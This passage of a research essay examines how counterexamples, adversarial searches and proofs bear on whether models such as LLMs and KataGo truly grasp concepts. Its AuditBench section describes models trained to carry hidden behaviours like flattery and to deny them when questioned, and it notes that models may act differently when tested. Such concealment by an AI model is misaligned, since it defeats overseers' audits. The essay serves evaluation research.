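### Potemkin understanding

Some models can explain a concept but fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. The paper defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept.

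Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct judgment of whether $x$ fits the concept, and $f(x)$ the model's judgment. A model has Potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in a keystone } S, \text{ but } f \neq f^*.$$

The team used definitions as keystones and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, which is a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing.

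These errors could come from unusual but consistent concepts. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example and then, in a separate query, to classify it. Disagreement between the two answers averaged 0.22 on the same scale, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. It could evidently detect the error but did not use this ability while writing.

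The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* points out that the study has no human baseline and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects to taking the psychology examples from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and to doubling the error rates. But the post's table halves all the scores, including those for producing and editing examples, whereas the paper says it rescaled only the classification scores in that test.

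Another of the paper's tests has a model write a question, answer it and later grade the answer. The score was 0.62, which the team calls a lower bound on the rate of Potemkin understanding. But when a model disagrees with its own answer, that may be only a slip in performance. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then did not agree with that answer.

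The formal definition is also very strict. A single mistake makes $f$ different from $f^*$, so a poet who once miscounted a syllable would be classed as having only Potemkin understanding of haiku.

### Useful features that people don't notice

Some errors in image recognition may come from patterns that really do help to identify objects, even though people don't notice them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider images from two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. If $f(x)$ measures the strength of some pattern in image $x$, the pattern is useful but not robust when

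$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

The pattern predicts the class on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a small change $\delta$.

They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that a classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random. Accuracy was 43.7% when every picture in a class was given the same wrong label, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would get 10%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures.

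This doesn't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate adversarial examples that exploit useful patterns from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network. They tell them apart by testing whether an altered picture also affects copies of the network trained from different random starts. When the changes to the pictures were small, many of the successful attacks exploited bugs.

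A counterexample in Go or arithmetic shows that the model is wrong, because the rules determine the right answer. A captured ring of stones comes off the board no matter how useful the network's way of judging it was in other positions. In image recognition, one can argue that the classifier isn't really wrong, because people chose both the labels and which pictures count as similar.

The account could still explain why networks learn the error. Most large loops in ordinary games may survive for other reasons, so treating a loop as safe could help in training and fail only when an adversary builds one that can be captured. Several Go programs misjudge loops, so the error isn't specific to one set of weights. But they could also share the error because similar networks learn the same faulty way of counting, whether or not loops predict safety.

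### A flawed concept or a different one

In online discussions of the Go result, commentators disagreed about whether KataGo has a flawed version of the human concepts or different ones. The argument began with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that any capable learner will arrive at certain concepts because they are natural ways to divide up the world. One commentator considered KataGo evidence against the hypothesis, because it seemed to have learned a concept very close to liberties but distinct from them. Another thought KataGo had a flawed approximation of the idea that groups with two eyes are alive.

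Another suggestion was that Go has two simple concepts that agree in almost every game. The correct one is more elegant mathematically, but the other is easier to compute because it doesn't require keeping track of which stones have already been counted.

These descriptions matter only if they predict different errors. If KataGo consistently counts a ring's liberties once per lap, it has a coherent concept that differs from the human one, and its errors should change predictably with the ring's length. If it has an approximation with gaps, its errors should vary irregularly from one kind of ring to another, and retraining should fix them a few at a time. The repairs so far fit the second description better, but nobody has published the measurements needed to test the first.

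### What one counterexample refutes

A model that uses a flawless general algorithm for some kind of input would get every input of that kind right, so one valid counterexample refutes the claim that it uses one. The counterexample does not show how the model gets the other inputs right. For example, a program that adds column by column but drops any carry into the twentieth column will get some sums wrong, yet it uses the same general procedure for the rest.

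An unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a collection of heuristics. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's solution isn't general just because people solve the problem differently. Researchers need separate evidence about how a model produces its correct answers to show that those also come from heuristics, such as the experiments that traced each digit in the one-layer adding network to only three columns.

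The leading explanation of KataGo's failure is that the network counts repeatedly around loops. Even if this is right, the network could still have a general method for groups without loops. Its trouble with some large groups that aren't rings suggests that its actual method is less tidy, but that evidence doesn't come from the failures on rings.

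## What it means when a strong search finds no counterexample

If a search finds no counterexample, either none exists or the search missed it. Simple statistics can rule out frequent failures, but only on the kind of input the search sampled. Any broader conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a share $p$ of the inputs in some distribution. The chance that $n$ independent samples include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

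$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero events do not mean zero risk. Under the rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion samples without a failure.

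The KataGo network of May 2023, which had trained on some positions with rings, won all 400 of its games against the original cyclic adversary when it used 1,600 visits a move. Its true rate of defeat was therefore probably below 0.75%, but only against that adversary and with that amount of search. Without search, the same network lost 5.9% of its games to the same adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo now had 4,096 visits a move.

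*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes an extreme case in which all of a model's failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that contains nearly all real inputs. The model could pass the test perfectly and fail almost every time in use. To apply the bound to real use, a tester needs separate evidence that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

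The samples also have to be independent. If a tester makes 50 versions of each of 100 word problems, a model that solves one version will probably solve most of the others, so the 5,000 questions provide less information than 5,000 unrelated ones. A standard correction divides the number of questions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions of each problem and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on versions of the same problem. With a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 questions are equivalent to about 850 independent ones. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate.

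When a search learns from its earlier attempts, Kaur counts the whole search as one trial. The 400 games above are 400 samples of one adversary's performance, but only one attempt to train an adversary. If ten searches with separate starts all failed, the exact formula would still allow a chance as high as 26% that the next one would succeed.

### Severe tests

Karl Popper held that passing a test supports a theory only if the test was a serious attempt to refute it. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, agrees but argues that Popper never adequately explained what makes an attempt serious. Popper asked for sincerity, but a sincere tester may still use a method that has almost no chance of finding the error. He also ranked theories by how well they had survived compared with their rivals, so a theory could count as the best tested even if nobody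 had tested it much.

In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) argues that when a test detects no error, this is good evidence that the error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected the error if it had been there. Mayo calls such a test severe. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same standard to algorithms, with a test designed so that an algorithm without the required property will probably fail it.

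Kaur's formulas make it possible to calculate how much a failed search should change someone's mind. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the search finds an apparent counterexample if the model lacks the concept, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one if the model has the concept. Each independent search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model lacks the concept by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

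With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one search that finds no counterexample cuts the odds by a factor of nine. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, it cuts them by a factor of only 1.5. The drop is smaller because a search that nearly always reports a counterexample, for instance because of a bad oracle, hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of model.

A model that uses a flawless general algorithm has no valid counterexamples, so $q_0$ is zero if the oracle is perfect. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance of a missing concept should lower it to 9% after a search with $q_1 = 0.9$ finds no counterexample. If $q_1$ was 0.2, the chance should fall only to 44%.

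A search can also test severely for one kind of failure and only weakly for another. For example, training the big adversary tested how KataGo handled rings but hardly tested it against the gift attack.

KataGo's first three years show that a long record without a known exploit can be weak evidence of robustness. After its release in 2019, professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. But hardly any of the many games played in that time tested whether KataGo could handle rings, because rings seldom matter in natural games and people had little reason to build them on purpose.

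### Planting faults to measure a search

Nobody knows $q_1$ in advance, but testers can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. In software testing this is called error seeding. If a search finds 60 of 100 planted faults, the tester might assume it also finds about 60% of the real ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that this works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and asks how anyone could ensure that in a neural network.

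Even in ordinary software, a search can miss most of the faults present. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, made 141,278 small changes to the code of seven programs and tested whether four popular fuzzers could detect them. The best fuzzer ran the changed code for 30.9% of the changes and detected 8.8% of them. Earlier studies found that 10% to 23% of such changes don't affect what a program does, so some of the missed changes were impossible to detect.

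The low score was partly due to the oracle. Fuzzers mostly look for crashes, and many of the changes they missed altered the program's output without crashing it. A Go search that counts only lost games has a similar limitation. It may reach a ring that KataGo misjudges, but if the adversary then fails to capture the ring, the game counts as a win for KataGo.

Researchers have also planted faults in language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. Another language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58%.

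That tool's success depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. It reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A tester who had planted faults only in the way that was easiest to detect would have greatly overestimated the investigator. These hidden behaviours are also habits rather than missing concepts, so the percentages don't apply to searches like those for KataGo's weaknesses.

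A model with a known flaw, which Kaur calls a positive control, can serve the same purpose as a planted fault. For arithmetic, a tester could run the search on the one-layer network that can't pass a carry through several columns. For Go, a tester studying KataGo's current networks could run the same search against the 2022 network, with the same starting point and computing budget. If the search found no way to beat the old network, its failure against a new one would mean little.

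Success on the old network would still give too high an estimate of $q_1$, because a searcher who knows about rings may choose settings that help to find them. The developers have also trained KataGo on the weaknesses that were easiest to find, so any that remain are probably harder to find. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. If the control doesn't do this, the search will look more sensitive than it is.

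### Adapting the search to the model

A search that works well on one model may work badly on another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied this with simulated robots. Their adversaries slightly alter what a robot senses, within a fixed limit, to make it perform badly. The team trained one kind of adversary with 432 settings against each of six defences. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another.

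The choice of attack method also mattered. The table shows a simulated walking robot's lowest scores under three attack methods, with two of the defences. Advis is the team's own defence.

| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would conclude that PA-ATLA was a much better defence, while one who used only Robust SARSA would conclude the opposite. Results varied widely around these scores, so the comparison between the two defences is uncertain, but judging PA-ATLA by SA-RL alone would clearly be a mistake.

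Averages over many attacks can also hide bad failures. In another of the team's comparisons, the robot with the best mean and median scores across all 432 settings failed catastrophically against some of them. These networks had only two layers of 64 neurons, so the study doesn't show how much tuning matters for larger models.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a step with no useful gradient or by processing the image at random. Standard attacks failed because they followed the gradient, but the classifiers still had counterexamples close to ordinary images. The researchers replaced the steps that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations,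 averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

An adaptive search should take account of how the model works and any defence the developers have added. For Go, this may mean not only retraining the adversary but also changing the starting point, the scoring function or how the adversary predicts its opponent's moves.

Using several methods helps because they find different things. In *AuditBench*, an investigator that could only chat found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations that an automatic auditing program had produced, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41, though its overall success rate fell slightly.

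### How success changes with computation

A search that has found nothing may not have run long enough. Plotting its success against the computation used shows whether it was still improving when it stopped, though a flat line at zero can be misleading. Partway through its training, the cyclic adversary almost never beat the patched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, yet the finished version won nearly all its games at that setting. Wang's team had also written several simple attacks by hand, and none worked well against the patched program. Someone who had stopped after those attacks, or partway through the adversary's training, could have reported that KataGo was robust.

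The adversary learned to beat KataGo playing without search long before it could beat a version that searched deeply, so the win rate against the version without search would have given an earlier warning. People looking for counterexamples should therefore also plot results against versions of the model that are easier to beat.

These curves are also useful for comparing models. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against networks that had been trained on rings, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor. They stopped because of a conference deadline, while the win rate against the May 2023 network still seemed to be rising. It had risen much more slowly than in the attack on the unrepaired network. The repair had increased the compute needed to beat KataGo but hadn't removed the weakness.

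A curve that levels off may only mean that the search is stuck. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, and the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did fairly badly against the victims they trained on, which made those victims look more robust than the others. But the ninth adversary beat all of them, even when the victims searched deeply. Tseng's team concluded that those three adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies. Restarting the search from several different networks would help to detect this, since the runs are less likely to all get stuck.

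### Proofs and estimates of rare failures

Some methods can support stronger conclusions than a failed search. The simplest is to check every legal input. For five-digit addition, this means 10 billion sums, or 10,000 batches of a million, which is practical for a small network. It is infeasible for Go or for questions in ordinary language.

Formal verification covers many inputs at once. One common approach starts with the range of values each input can take and calculates the resulting range for each neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. If every value in the final range is acceptable, there is no counterexample among those inputs. Andam and colleagues use such bounds to train their robots.

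The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones because the method doesn't keep track of how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, a simple range calculation puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. These errors build up over many layers. Verification also needs an exact statement of what counts as a right answer, which is easy to give for "a tiny change in what the robot senses must not change its action much" but much harder for "KataGo judges every ring correctly".

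Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. Without knowledge of the mechanism, a proof requires running the network on every possible list. With knowledge of what each part of the network does, a proof can cover many lists at once. The team tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starts and found that a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee. The main obstacle was the small errors that the account left unexplained, because a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all add up.

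Proofs like these still cover only toy tasks, but they address whether a model lacks a concept more directly than a search can. The networks that successfully learned to add would be a natural next case, since researchers have already worked out how they combine carries.

When a proof is out of reach, it may still be possible to estimate a failure rate that is too low for random sampling to measure. One method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution $G$ in which failures are more common than in the real distribution $D$, and then corrects for the difference:

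$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{D(x_i)}{G(x_i)}.$$

If an input is 1,000 times as likely under $G$ as under $D$, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This weighting works well if $G$ covers all the important kinds of failure. If $G$ misses one, the estimate will usually be too low, just as a search that never builds rings will not find KataGo's weakness to them.

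Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested such estimates in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using transformers with up to four layers and outputs with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave the best results. Another method modelled the network's activations on ordinary inputs and calculated how often they would produce the rare output. It was less accurate, but it can give an estimate above zero even when no sample has produced that output. Both methods beat random sampling. The inputs came from simple distributions that the researchers specified exactly, which isn't possible for the questions people ask a chatbot.

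Proof and sampling can also work together. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of a safety program that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the inputs it receives. A solver can prove that every smaller input is safe. Sampling then only has to cover the rest, so each sample is about 176 times as informative. On programs whose rare failures were concentrated in particular regions, their tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same guarantee.

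The tool works on ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, not neural networks, but testers can use the same idea. For five-digit addition, they could check every sum with the longest possible carry and then sample the rest.

### Reliable behaviour without a general algorithm

Even a perfect result on every legal input wouldn't show how the model gets its answers. A lookup table with all 10 billion five-digit sums would pass an exhaustive test without doing any addition. A small network can't store that many answers, so success on sums it has never seen rules out pure memorisation, but the network may still be using a set of partial rules that together always give the right answer.

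The same could happen in Go. If developers kept adding new kinds of ring to KataGo's training, the network might eventually learn enough separate rules to survive every attack anyone could practically carry out. For a player who wants a reliable opponent, this would be as good as a general way to judge rings. Surviving a strong search is therefore better evidence that a model behaves reliably than that it has a particular concept. Kaur similarly distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings of a harmful request from one that avoids the harm however someone words the request.

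The difference would matter again if the inputs changed. A network with separate rules for the rings it had practised might fail on a larger board, and an adding network might fail on longer numbers. Such failures wouldn't count against a claim limited to the original range, but success on the new inputs would be evidence of a general method, as would success on a kind of ring that the developers had deliberately left out of training. Experiments on the activations can provide more direct evidence, as they did for carries in the adding networks.

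### What to report after a search that finds nothing

Readers can judge how much such a search shows if the report includes the following:

- the exact claim, with the legal inputs, the oracle, and the amount of search or reasoning the model could use
- the number of independent trials, what counted as one trial, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate
- the distribution the inputs came from, and any evidence that it resembles real use
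- the number of original problems or positions, if many inputs are variants of the same ones
- every search method, starting point and setting, including those the searchers abandoned
- whether the searchers tuned or trained each method against this particular model
- how often the same search, with the same budget, found planted faults or known flaws in another model, and how hard those were to find
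- a plot of the best results against computation, and the reason for stopping
- the model's worst results as well as its average
- the kinds of failure that the search could probably have found, and those it was unlikely to reach
- any set of inputs that the researchers checked completely or covered with a proof
- separate evidence about the mechanism, if the report claims that the model has a concept or uses a general algorithm.
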